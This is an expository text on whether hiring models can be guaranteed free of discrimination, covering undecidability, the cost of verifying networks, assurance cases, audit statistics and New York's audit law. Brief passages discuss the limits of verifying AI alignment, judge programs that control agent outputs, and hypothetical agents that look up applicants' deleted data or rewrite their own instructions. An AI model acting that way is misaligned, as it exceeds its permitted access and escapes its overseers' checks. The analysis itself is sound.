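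Dougherty (2026) argues in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* that randomness can help make a procedure ethically defensible, for example when people must share something scarce. This is persuasive when an employer has more suitable applicants than places and no good way to rank them. But the employer first has to decide who is suitable. If only people who satisfy the rule about Java, experience and employment gaps can enter the lottery, the gap condition may exclude more women than men before it begins.

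A guarantee of non-discrimination therefore makes sense in itself. It becomes hard to give once an employer uses information about applicants, because any useful fact may be more common in one group than in another.

### Written rules and human recruiters

The rule about Java, experience and gaps shows that written rules have this difficulty too. Coming from data does not by itself set models apart. The softball model came from data, but it has a single yes-or-no input, so two tests show everything it does. A written rule with 50,000 interacting conditions would be too complex for anyone to understand by reading it.

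A model's size matters more, as does whether a person chose each of its conditions for a reason. An employer with a large fitted model may have to argue about whether it discriminates without knowing exactly what it does, which adds to the existing problem of defining discrimination.

Nobody can guarantee that human recruiters will never discriminate either, and researchers have measured discrimination by them. If employers could use only selection methods with such a guarantee, they would have to stop hiring or choose applicants by lottery. A guarantee is therefore not a sensible condition for using a model. It is reasonable, however, to ask for more evidence about a model than about one recruiter, because a single model may repeat the same fault in a million decisions. That evidence is also easier to get, because an auditor can rerun a model on an altered application, while a recruiter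 shown the altered version may remember the original.

*They want “statistical proof”—whatever that is!* (Gelman, 2020) discusses a newspaper column that proposed letting job applicants sue if they encounter a feature such as a check for employment gaps. The employer would then have to provide "statistical proof" from audits that its hiring platform was not unlawfully discriminating. Gelman, a statistician, thought the larger problem was "an inappropriate desire for certainty". He preferred to ask for "strong statistical evidence", which it is possible to provide.

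Gelman is right about what statistics can provide, although the columnist may have meant proof in the legal sense, evidence that persuades a court. One of Gelman's readers suggested that proof would be easy if the law set official quotas and limited how far an algorithm's results could differ from them, but conceded that this would be accounting rather than statistics. It would work for last year's decisions, because an employer can count all of them, but it can't cover people who apply next year.

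A small employer may be unable to get even strong evidence. Another reader imagined a hardware store that hires one person a year and has hired nine white men in nine years. If 80 per cent of the suitable applicants were white men, an unbiased owner would produce that record about 13 per cent of the time. If only a third were, an unbiased owner would produce it about once in 20,000 times. The store may have no record of who applied, in which case nobody can tell which calculation applies.

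### Rice's theorem

Some writers give a different reason, from the theory of computation, for thinking a guarantee impossible. In 1953 Henry Rice proved a theorem about semantic properties of programs, which are properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no single program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

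The proof starts with a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Suppose a program called HALTS could always determine whether a given program eventually stops. Somebody could write a program that runs HALTS on its own code, then loops forever if HALTS outputs "stops" and stops if it outputs "never stops". HALTS would be wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Now suppose a program called FAIR could always tell whether a hiring program ever gives different results to two applications that differ only in their pronouns. Take any program *M* and write a hiring program that handles every application in two steps:

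1. Run *M* and ignore its result.
2. Pass the applicant if the application uses "he", and reject the applicant if it uses "she".

If *M* never stops, the hiring program never reaches the second step, so it gives no results and doesn't discriminate. If *M* does stop, the hiring program discriminates. FAIR's output for the hiring program would therefore show whether *M* stops, but Turing showed that no program can always determine that. The same construction works for other non-trivial semantic properties, with the two cases reversed if a program that never answers lacks the property.

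This limit is real, but *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) points out that it implies little about any particular program. The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about *every* program. Anyone can still read the three conditions of the hiring rule and see that none of them depends on pronouns.

A checker can also avoid mistakes by sometimes declining to answer. For instance, it could approve programs that never receive the applicant's pronouns and give no verdict on the rest. It would miss some fair programs, but every program it approved would satisfy the pronoun requirement.

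*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a limit on checkers of this more cautious kind. If an AI system never makes a false claim, and people assume that it never does, then there is a program that always stops, and those people can easily prove it, but the system can never output that answer. The proof builds this program out of the system itself, much as Turing's argument uses HALTS to build a program that HALTS gets wrong. An employer has no reason to expect a résumé model to be built out of the system that checks it.

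Limits on size and time make a bigger difference because they leave a finite number of inputs to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. If its input has *L* bits, a checker can try all 2^*L* inputs, so a computer could in principle always answer the question. The same is true of other programs with a time limit. A hiring program that must answer within a fixed number of steps can read only a limited number of characters, so a checker could try every application up to that length.

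### The cost of checking one network

Trying all 2^*L* inputs soon becomes impractical, and no other method is likely to be fast in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved this problem NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the usual kind of neuron. The problem is to decide whether some input that meets given linear conditions leads to an output that meets others.

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as it can here by running the network once. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. All known methods for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists.

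Katz and colleagues proved this by turning a famous puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or *c* is true", some of which may say that an unknown is false. The task is to satisfy all the conditions at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron can check each condition:

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*))

This gives 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. If a condition includes "*a* is false", the network uses 1 − *a* instead of *a*. With *n* conditions, the *y*s add up to *n* only when every condition holds.

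One more neuron turns the puzzle into a question about discrimination. Let the unknowns be yes-or-no facts about an applicant, let *S* be the sum of the *y*s, and let *w* be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The network calculates

*h* = max(0, *S* − *n* + 1 − *w*)

and passes the applicant if *h* is 1. If some combination of facts satisfies all the conditions, a man with those facts passes and a woman with the same facts fails. If no combination does, everybody fails and sex makes no difference. A method that could always quickly find out whether a network treats identical men and women differently could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

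That does not make every network hard to check. Katz and colleagues used their tool, also called Reluplex, on 45 networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, while earlier specialised tools could handle only about 10 to 20 in a single layer. They proved, for instance, that the networks always advise that the way is clear if the other aircraft is far enough away. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that Reluplex, unlike general solvers, delays splitting the problem into cases for as long as it can. Reluplex's running time can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

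NP-completeness is therefore a reason to expect that large networks will be hard to check, but it does not show that a particular employer's network is one of the hard ones. If the network has no input for sex, no two inputs can differ only in sex, so there is no such pair to search for.

Language models are harder to check. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformer encoders, networks that read a text and classify it. It examines the problem of deciding whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. Many other checks can be put in this form, such as whether the encoder accepts any text that breaks a rule. For a class of encoders that theorists often study, no program can always answer correctly when texts can be any length. Such a program does exist if the length is limited, or if the encoder uses arithmetic with a fixed number of digits,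 as real computers do. But the problem can still be NEXPTIME-hard, which means that even checking a proposed answer may take exponentially long.

An employer might also want to know whether a new version of a model treats every applicant exactly as the old version did. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that, for a simplified kind of transformer, deciding whether two models are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially in the worst case. The paper still encourages researchers to try existing verification techniques on transformers, since a worst-case result does not show how well those techniques work on the models people use.

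How hard a system is to check can depend more on how many steps it may take than on its size. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) examines networks with at most four neurons in each layer that repeatedly take their own output as their next input. The problem is to decide whether any starting point in a given region ever leads to a particular region of outputs. When the number of steps is limited and the limit is written as tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. When the limit is written as a binary number, it is NEXP-complete, because a hundred binary digits can stand for more steps than any computer could run. With no limit, it is undecidable.

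A résumé model that runs once per application falls outside the undecidable case. The proof of undecidability also relies on storing an unlimited string of symbols in a single number, which is impossible on a computer that gives each number a fixed amount of memory.

### Stronger conclusions, and systems with tools

Dougherty draws a much broader conclusion from Rice's theorem, writing that the guarantees of automated content moderation, code review and checks on the behaviour of AI systems "can never be total". This does not follow, because the theorem concerns arbitrary programs and a company may need a guarantee about only one. His better suggestion is that students ask whether a company's claims would require deciding a property of *arbitrary* programs. A vendor makes such a claim if it promises a tool that can detect discrimination in any hiring software without ever being wrong or undecided,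 but not if it promises something exact about its own model.

Großmann reviews many of the same hardness results to argue that nobody can generally guarantee how a complex AI system will behave in open-ended use. He is more careful, though, acknowledging that the results concern the worst case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

The premises of Rice's theorem are more realistic for a model that can use tools. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to AI agents and gives "this agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property that no analysis can decide for all programs. Suppose an employer gives a language model web access and lets it write and run programs, keep notes, and work on each application until it stops on its own. The system might then run any program. It could also look up an applicant online and recover information the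 employer had deleted from the application.

Every real computer has finite memory, so a large enough second computer could in principle examine all its states. Melo and colleagues accept this but note that a memory of only a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states. They also show that a language model limited to a fixed number of words is guaranteed to stop, but a program that keeps calling it may not stop. They would restore the guarantee by adding a counter that forces the whole system to stop.

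Developers could instead control what the system does through its design, without relying on analysis of the model. A second program, the judge, would check each output and replace any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. A payment system that refuses refunds above a limit, whatever the agent attempts, works in much the same way. For the pronoun requirement, an employer could run every application in both versions and send any that get different results to a recruiter. But a judge that sees one application at a time can't check selection rates. Melo and colleagues concede that the main difficulty is defining the judge, and that replacing outputs may make the system less accurate.

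Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, thinks that limiting systems to finite ones does not make the guarantee possible. He accepts that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though doing so may be impractical. But he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every formal statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. He adds that if a system can rewrite itself, no program can always tell in advance whether a safe version will remain safe after its next change. In his view, a safety certificate is sure to remain valid only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour.

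This argument applies to a single procedure that covers every system and every possible change, but an employer has a smaller task. It can keep using the old model while it fits a new one and tries to verify it, and stay with the old one if verification takes too long. An agent that revises its own instructions while it assesses applicants is closer to the system Gumbau Mezquita describes, because it may act on a change before anyone has checked it. His result gives an employer a good reason to forbid such changes, but not a reason to give up on verifying a model that stays the same.

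### Four kinds of impossibility

People who call a guarantee impossible may mean that it would contradict itself, that no computer could check it, that nobody could have enough evidence for it, or that an employer could not manage the work. These obstacles apply to different claims.

| Claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| The model has equal selection rates, true positive rates and precision for every group | Logic, if base rates differ and any qualified applicant passes |
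| This tool can always tell whether any program discriminates | Computation, because of Rice's theorem |
| This network never gives different results to applicants who differ only in sex | Cost of computation, if the network is large and takes sex as an input |
| Women's selection rate next year will be at least four-fifths of men's | Evidence, because nobody has seen next year's applicants |
| Nobody at this company will make the hiring process discriminatory | Practice, because many people can change the process |

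Only the obstacles of logic and of Rice's theorem are absolute. An employer can avoid the first by choosing one measure instead of three, and the second by seeking a proof about one model instead of a tool for all programs. The amount of computation required depends on the network and may fall as solvers improve. More applicants would provide better evidence about selection rates, though never about people who have yet to apply. The practical obstacles depend on how many people can change the prompt, the pass mark or the job advertisement, and an employer can reduce that number.

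The table omits the promise that a model "never discriminates" because the promise does not specify a property. If the vendor means that the model satisfies every measure, the promise is usually contradictory. If the vendor means that applicants who differ only in sex get the same result, the vendor may be able to prove it, but the proof would not rule out discrimination through proxies such as softball. For a model that makes useful distinctions between applicants, no exact version of the promise can be proved and also cover everything people mean by discrimination.

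## What can be claimed in place of a guarantee

An employer can make a narrower claim than "our model never discriminates" and support it with evidence. Suppose a company uses a résumé scorer to screen applicants for developer jobs. In six months, 6,000 men and 6,000 women apply, and the scorer passes 1,200 of the men and 1,044 of the women. The selection rates are 20 per cent for men and 17.4 per cent for women, so the impact ratio, the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.87. With samples of this size, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true ratio is above 0.817.

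### A weak claim and a strong one

The company could describe this result in a way that sounds reassuring and commits it to very little:

> We have tested our hiring model for bias and found no evidence of discrimination.

Or it could write:

> Version 3.2 of the résumé scorer, with a pass mark of 60, passes women at no less than four-fifths the rate it passes men among people who apply for developer jobs through our website. We have 95 per cent confidence in this, based on all 12,000 applications we received between January and June. The claim expires on 31 December, or earlier if anyone changes the model, the pass mark or the way we advertise.

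Both statements are true of the same model, but each part of the strong one closes off a way of misleading the reader.

| Part of the claim | In the strong version | What the company could hide by leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | The model fails the measure the reader has in mind |
| Groups | Women and men | The company never compared these groups |
| Population | People who apply for developer jobs through the website | The test used different applicants |
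| Model version | 3.2 | The company has since replaced the model |
| Cut-off | Pass mark of 60 | The company uses a higher pass mark, with a larger disparity |
| Confidence level | 95 per cent | The sample was too small to show much |
| Expiry | 31 December, or any listed change | The result is out of date |

The strong claim is still narrow. It doesn't cover race or age, compare qualified women with qualified men, or explain why a particular woman failed. But a critic with the application records could disprove it if it were false, which nobody could do with the weak claim.

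Software can help a company keep such claims tied to the right model. In *MLTEing Models*, Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues describe a tool in which a team first lists the properties a model must have, then records a measurement of each and the range of values it will accept. In their example, a named version of a model must have an accuracy above 0.85. The tool's three categories of property were functionality, robustness and costs, so the company would have to add fairness. Practitioners had not yet evaluated the tool. Listing the properties first is useful because it stops a company from picking whichever measure the model happens to pass.

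### Assurance cases

The strong claim does not include a reason to accept an impact ratio of 0.8. Safety engineers deal with this kind of problem by writing an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The aviation and nuclear power industries have used assurance cases for decades. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) extends the method to goals such as fairness. *Annexe 5*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), also lists fairness and bias mitigation among the goals such a case can have.

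*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) describes an assurance case with three levels: a general claim at the top, more specific claims that spell out what it means, and evidence at the bottom. The case also needs a context. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) explains that "no goal can be assured universally" and gives the example of an aeroplane, which is not safe for an untrained person to fly.

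Hauer, Adler and Zweig, in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, apply the method to a system for job applications. They would bring together developers, lawyers, ethicists and members of the affected groups to collect examples of decisions that people might find unfair. The group would then choose measures to detect those situations, set a threshold for each and turn them into automatic tests. The top-level claim is only that the system is "fair enough", because Hauer and colleagues consider a system free of discrimination impossible in principle.

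In their example, "fair enough" means fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. This is a poor standard from an applicant's point of view. Brookings points out that proving algorithmic discrimination in court may be very difficult, because a claimant would often need data on many other candidates. A company could therefore face little risk of a lawsuit precisely because nobody can see what its model does. The claim should concern how the scorer treats applicants, as in this small case:

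| Part of the case | For the résumé scorer | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The scorer is fair enough to women to use for first screening until 31 December | The argument below |
| Context | Version 3.2, pass mark of 60, developer jobs, applications through the website | Company records |
| Claim 1 | Women pass at no less than four-fifths of men's rate | 12,000 applications, with a lower bound of 0.817 |
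| Claim 2 | Changing pronouns and first names changes the result for fewer than 3 applications in 10,000 | 10,000 random paired tests without a failure |
| Claim 3 | Every input is relevant to the job | A list of inputs with a reason for each, which developers have reviewed |
| Claim 4 | The company will notice and act if women's selection rate falls | A monitoring plan with a rule for suspending the scorer |
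| **Argument (judgement)** | **Claims 1 to 4 together make the scorer fair enough** | **The judgement of the people who approve the case** |

Two people could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about the last row. One might think 0.8 is too low, or that the case should compare qualified applicants. Claim 3 also takes some judgement, because people can dispute whether an input is relevant. Where it takes specialist knowledge to follow the link between evidence and claim, Kaas and colleagues recommend writing that link down in words a lay reader can understand. The company would have to record why it accepted 0.8 instead of 0.9, and a critic could then challenge that reason.

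The case needs several claims because a company can satisfy any one of them in a bad way. Kaas and colleagues imagine developers who find that their model discriminates against women and add a rule that selects one woman for every man. The rule could equalise the selection rates, but it wouldn't show that the model had started to assess women properly. Kaas and colleagues would also count records of who took part in the design as evidence. Such records can show that women had a chance to object to an input, but a diverse team can still build a model that penalises softball.

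### Doubts that could defeat the case

In engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of an assurance case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it.

Suppose an analyst discovers that the company's figures left out 800 women whom the scorer rejected because it could not read their résumés, and that this happened to no men. With those women included, 1,044 of 6,800 women passed and the ratio is 0.77, which rebuts claim 1.

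Suppose instead that the application form doesn't ask for sex, and the company guessed it from first names. If the guesses were wrong for one in ten men and one in ten women, each group in the figures includes some members of the other, which makes their selection rates look more alike than they are. Correcting for this lowers the bound from 0.817 to about 0.78. This undercuts the claim without rebutting it, because the true ratio may well be above 0.8, but the evidence no longer shows that it is.

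According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a team can settle a defeater by refuting it with evidence. For example, the company could survey its applicants and find that 99 per cent of the guesses were right, which would leave the bound at about 0.81. If the team cannot refute the defeater, it has to change the argument or the system, or take the system out of use.

A team can also dismiss a doubt too easily. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for every dismissal so that reviewers can check it. It also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. For instance, a company could look thorough by listing and answering a dozen trivial doubts.

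More generally, people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as probably the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

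Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that research has shown it to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of a project, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible concern.

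*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that teams search systematically for defeaters and sometimes write a counter-case, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. Counter-cases seem well suited to hiring. Someone who had to argue that a scorer discriminates against women would list the words women use more often than men do and check how each affects the score. They would quickly find a penalty for "softball", which the author of the original case had no particular reason to look for.

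The company still chooses who writes the counter-case, and perhaps who reviews it. Brookings compares two audits of hiring vendors. HireVue paid an auditing firm that looked only at documents about one assessment and did not test the model or analyse its data. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release. The Northeastern University researchers who audited Pymetrics were paid through a grant before they had any results. They examined data and source code and kept the right to publish. Two audits cannot establish that how the auditors were paid made the difference, but paying reviewers in advance and letting them publish are easy precautions.

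The people who write an assurance case can be biased, as can those who choose an audit's measure, so an assurance case can be wrong just as an audit result can. But if the company publishes the case, outsiders can see which step to challenge, which is an advantage over an audit result alone.

### Fewer inputs and a readable model

The company can also change the scorer to make its claims easier to support. For example, it could use only a few inputs and state a reason for each. A team can write reasons for twelve inputs, but not for 50,000 terms. If the twelve inputs are yes-or-no questions, there are only 2^12 = 4,096 possible combinations of answers, and a computer can score them all.

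A simple form helps as well. Suppose the company replaces its scorer with a card that gives points for three things:

| Item | Points | Men who have it | Women who have it | Points × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 4 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Five years' experience | 3 | 60% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Contributions to open-source software | 2 | 30% | 10% | 0.4 |

Because the points add up, so do the differences. If *w* is the number of points for an item, and *m* and *f* are the shares of men and women who have it, then

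men's average score − women's average score = sum of *w* × (*m* − *f*) over all items

Open-source work accounts for more than half of the 0.7-point gap, although it earns the fewest points. The company can now ask whether developers need experience writing software for public projects, or whether asking about it mostly favors people with free evenings. If a model combines its inputs in complicated ways, there is no single correct way to divide the gap among them.

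Anyone with the card and the percentages can also work out on paper how the pass mark affects the ratio of women's pass rate to men's. At a pass mark of 7, an applicant needs both Java and experience, so if the items are unrelated within each sex, 48 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women pass, a ratio of 0.83. At 6, open-source work can make up for a lack of experience, and the ratio falls to 0.76. At 9, an applicant needs Java, experience and open-source work, and the ratio is 0.28.

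However, such a short card will probably reject some good developers whom a larger model would select. The size of this loss depends on the job. Limiting the card to criteria relevant to the job also does not remove every disparity. At a pass mark of 7, the entire difference comes from experience, which the job may need.

### A margin above the threshold

A small change in the applicants can push a ratio of 0.83 below 0.8. If the share of female applicants with five years' experience falls from 50 to 47 per cent, and nothing else changes, the ratio drops to 0.78. The company could allow for such changes by requiring a ratio of at least 0.9 when it approves a model, while still claiming only 0.8.

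The employer might widen the margin by asking whether the job needs five years' experience. If three years are enough, and 75 per cent of men and 68 per cent of women have that much, the ratio at a pass mark of 7 is 0.91. The share of women with enough experience would then have to fall by more than eight points before the claim became false. But a margin protects only against changes that somebody has estimated. If a new version of a language model halves women's selection rate, the claim will be false even with a starting ratio of 0.91.

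### Monitoring with a stopping rule

Sabuncuoglu and colleagues propose software that keeps gathering evidence after a system goes into use, and Hauer and colleagues also consider a single assessment insufficient. But a company that only monitors the figures can keep postponing action. It needs a rule set in advance for when to suspend the scorer, and the rule must not produce a false alarm just because the company checks often.

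A company with equal numbers of male and female applicants can follow a simple rule. It starts with a score of 1, then multiplies the score by 1.069 each time the model passes a man and by 0.921 each time it passes a woman. If the score reaches 20, the company suspends the model.

The multipliers compare two possibilities, that the impact ratio is still 0.87 and that it has fallen to 0.75. With a ratio of 0.87, women are 0.87 ÷ 1.87, or 46.5 per cent, of the people who pass. With 0.75, they are 42.9 per cent. Each woman who passes is therefore 42.9 ÷ 46.5 = 0.921 times as likely under the second possibility, and each man is 57.1 ÷ 53.5 = 1.069 times as likely. While the ratio stays at 0.87, the average multiplier is

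0.465 × 0.921 + 0.535 × 1.069 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and has this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone looks at it. The same limit holds if the ratio is above 0.87.

If the ratio falls to 0.75 at the start of monitoring, the rule detects the fall after about 1,100 successful applicants on average. The company passes about 350 people a month at that ratio, so detection would take a little over three months. A fall to 0.6 would take less than a month to detect, but a fall to 0.80 would take about two years. The company needs an expiry date as well as a stopping rule, because a new test of 12,000 applicants can find a small change that the rule would miss for a long time. It must also recalculate the multipliers if the mix of applicants changes, or an influx of men could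 set off the alarm by itself.

### Review and appeal

Statistics about groups can miss a fault that affects a few people. Suppose the scorer miscounts experience for people who took a career break, and wrongly rejects 100 of them. If each has a 5 per cent chance of appealing, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will. One appeal can expose the fault if the reviewer looks for its cause and then checks other applicants with career breaks. Reversing only that one decision would leave the other 99 people without a remedy.

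Applicants also need a specific reason for their rejection, such as "your experience counted as four years", so that they have something to dispute. The reviewer should read the application before seeing the score, because there is evidence that people often follow a biased system's recommendations. The company cannot tell from appeals how common a fault is, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. To estimate that, it could also have somebody review a random selection of rejections.

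### Whether to wait for a guarantee

Someone could accept that all of these measures help and still object to the scorer. On a strict view, nobody should let a system decide about people's livelihoods without guaranteeing that it treats them properly. The company gets the savings from faster screening, while the applicants bear the risk of a mistake and had no say. A 95 per cent confidence level does not help a woman whom the scorer rejected because of her hobby. She will probably never find out, and, as Brookings notes, companies do not go out of business because their algorithms discriminate. It seems reasonable to require whoever imposes such a risk to show beforehand that it is acceptable.

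The opposing view is that the company will reject most applicants by some method anyway, so the scorer should be compared with the recruiters it would replace. Brookings argues roughly this, saying that hiring before algorithms was also biased and "should not necessarily be considered preferable". A ban on systems without a guarantee would protect applicants only if whatever replaced them were better.

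The best measure of what the scorer would replace comes from a field experiment reported in Kline, Rose and Walters's *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). The researchers sent 83,643 fictitious applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. They aimed for 125 jobs per employer, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. The researchers varied sex, age and other details at random, then recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

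Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other characteristics. It was steady over time, with employers contacting applicants with white names more often in 12 of the 13 months, but it varied between employers, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The 20 per cent of employers that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5 per cent.

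Men and women did equally well on average, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms.

These results support comparing a scorer with human recruiters, since they show that ordinary hiring by large companies falls well short of a guarantee against discrimination. They also show that the four-fifths rule can be a weak standard. The ratio of the two contact rates is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the only systematic difference between the applicants was the race their names suggested. A company should therefore use the same paired test to compare its scorer with its recruiters, and not treat a ratio above 0.8 as proof that the scorer is better.

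The figures may partly reflect screening software as well as human judgement, because the applications went through the employers' websites, some of which may have used it. Kline and colleagues found that gaps varied little between the outside companies that run those websites, which suggests that software did not cause the differences between employers. They tested only entry-level jobs at very large firms, and measured only the first response. An earlier review of US experiments found a larger gap, with white applicants receiving 36 per cent more callbacks.

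An average for 108 employers is also a poor guide to any one of them. A scorer with a one-point gap would narrow the gap at many of these firms but widen it at a firm whose recruiters have none. Most companies don't know which group they are in. Each employer in the experiment received about 770 applications on average, and a simple comparison of two groups of 385 has a standard error of about three points, which is larger than the average gap.

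Reorganising the human process is another alternative to using a scorer. In the experiment, firms that handled callbacks more centrally had much smaller racial gaps. This is a correlation, and centralising might not have the same effect elsewhere. But a company that compares a carefully designed scorer with a badly organised human process may be setting too low a standard for the scorer.

### One model at many employers

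Even a model that beats the recruiters at every company could leave some applicants worse off. Suppose a qualified developer applies to ten companies, each of which has a 40 per cent chance of rejecting her. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. If all ten use the same model with the same pass mark, and she sends each the same résumé, they all give the same answer, so the chance of ten rejections is 40 per cent. The average number of rejections is four in both cases. If only five companies share the model and the other five decide independently, ten rejections are still about 40 times as likely as when all ten decide independently.

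Human decisions are not independent either. Kline and colleagues could not rule out that all 108 employers favoured white names at least slightly. But the size of that preference varied, and some employers favoured men while others favoured women, so a woman who did badly at one company might do better at another. A shared model removes much of that variation. As noted earlier, when one provider assessed all the applicants, more of them than expected were rejected everywhere. This suggests that the concern is a practical one, though it doesn't show how many of those applicants were qualified.

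A vendor can correct a fault in a shared model for every client at once, whereas retraining the recruiters at 108 companies would take longer. But until someone finds the fault, it affects the same people at every company that uses the model. Comparing the model with one company's recruiters cannot detect this. A vendor with many clients should therefore also count the applicants its model rejects at every company they apply to, and compare that number with the number expected if each company made its own decisions.

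## How the law assigns responsibility without a guarantee

Lawmakers have mostly not required employers to guarantee that a hiring model never discriminates. New York City requires employers to have their models tested and publish the results. The European Union will require vendors and employers to follow a set process for managing risk. US discrimination law lets rejected applicants sue.

| Approach | Evidence required | What the evidence can show |
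|---|---|---|
| Required testing | Pass rates by sex and race, calculated every year | Whether groups passed at different rates in the audited data |
| Required process | Records of how the vendor and employer looked for risks and what they did | Whether they took care |
| Liability after the event | Proof from applicants of a disparity and its cause | Whether this model harmed these people, often years later |

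### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer in the city may not use an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published the results. The employer must also tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Using the median can hide a disparity at the employer's actual pass mark. In the earlier bell-curve example, where women's average score was slightly lower than men's, the ratio was 0.73 at a pass mark that only 16 per cent of men reached. If the sample had equal numbers of men and women, about 54 per cent of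 the men and 46 per cent of the women would score above the median, so the audit would give a ratio of 0.85.

The audit omits age and disability, and it does not compare qualified applicants with one another. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave open whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process. As Gaebler and colleagues point out, Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a disparity. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 and changes nothing has complied with it, though it may have broken other laws.

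Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues (2024) found in *Null Compliance* that published audits omitted 20 per cent of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. The city adopted the exemption because small samples give unreliable ratios, but reliability depends mainly on how many people a group contains, not on its share of the pool. An auditor may leave out a group of 10,000 applicants, which is plenty for a useful estimate, if they make up 1 per cent of a pool of a million, but must report the ratio for a group of 30 if they make up 3 per cent of a pool of 1,000.

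### Which employers published an audit

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because an employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same model when only one needs an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. When Consumer Reports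 wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

Published audits may understate how often hiring tools fail the four-fifths rule. Only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told another group of researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 employers with good results publish them but only two of the others do, about 4 per cent of the published audits show a low ratio.

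An employer has a financial reason to withhold bad audit results. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500. A published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers withheld bad results, but they describe one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

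A later count found more audits but not many more employers. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

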